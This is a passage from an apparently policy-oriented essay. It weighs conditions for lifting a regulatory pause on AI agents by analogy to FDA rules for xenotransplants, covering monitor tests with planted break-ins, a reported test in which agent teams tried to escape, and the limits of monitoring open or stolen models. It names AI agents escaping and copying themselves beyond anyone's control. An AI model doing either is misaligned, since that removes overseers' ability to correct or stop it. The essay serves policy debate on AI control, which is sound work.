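The second condition is easier to meet. A regulator could plant a hundred fake break-ins in a developer's systems and require the monitor to find, say, 95 of them within an hour. OpenAI ran a rough version of this test this autumn, in which teams of agents tried to escape, but the company judged its own repairs. A real exit condition would need an outsider to judge them. Keeping old models and logs, the equivalent of the 50-year archive of blood samples, is easier still. However, a developer can't monitor stolen or downloaded copies of a model the way doctors can call a patient back for blood tests. The condition would therefore rule out open release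 of these agents, and people who value open models would have a fair complaint.

The third condition is easy to satisfy on paper. In 1997 the FDA required only that patients understand the risk, and the later guideline also asked sponsors to offer counselling to patients' families and close contacts. An AI developer can warn its customers, but Hugging Face never agreed to be a target of OpenAI's agents. A legislature could consent on behalf of others who haven't agreed to the risk. Its vote would be easy to verify, but it would be a political judgement and would not show whether the agents were safe.

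A well-funded company could probably meet the measurable parts of these conditions within months, as Diacrin did, so the pause would be unlikely to last too long but might end too early. If the worst outcome is a break-in that engineers can detect and repair, good monitoring makes up for a weak test before release. If an agent could copy itself beyond anyone's control, monitoring would come too late, and safety would depend entirely on the first condition, the one testers can only partly measure. On present evidence, a regulator could reasonably let such agents resume supervised work on isolated computers but keep the pause on unsupervised work with internet access.
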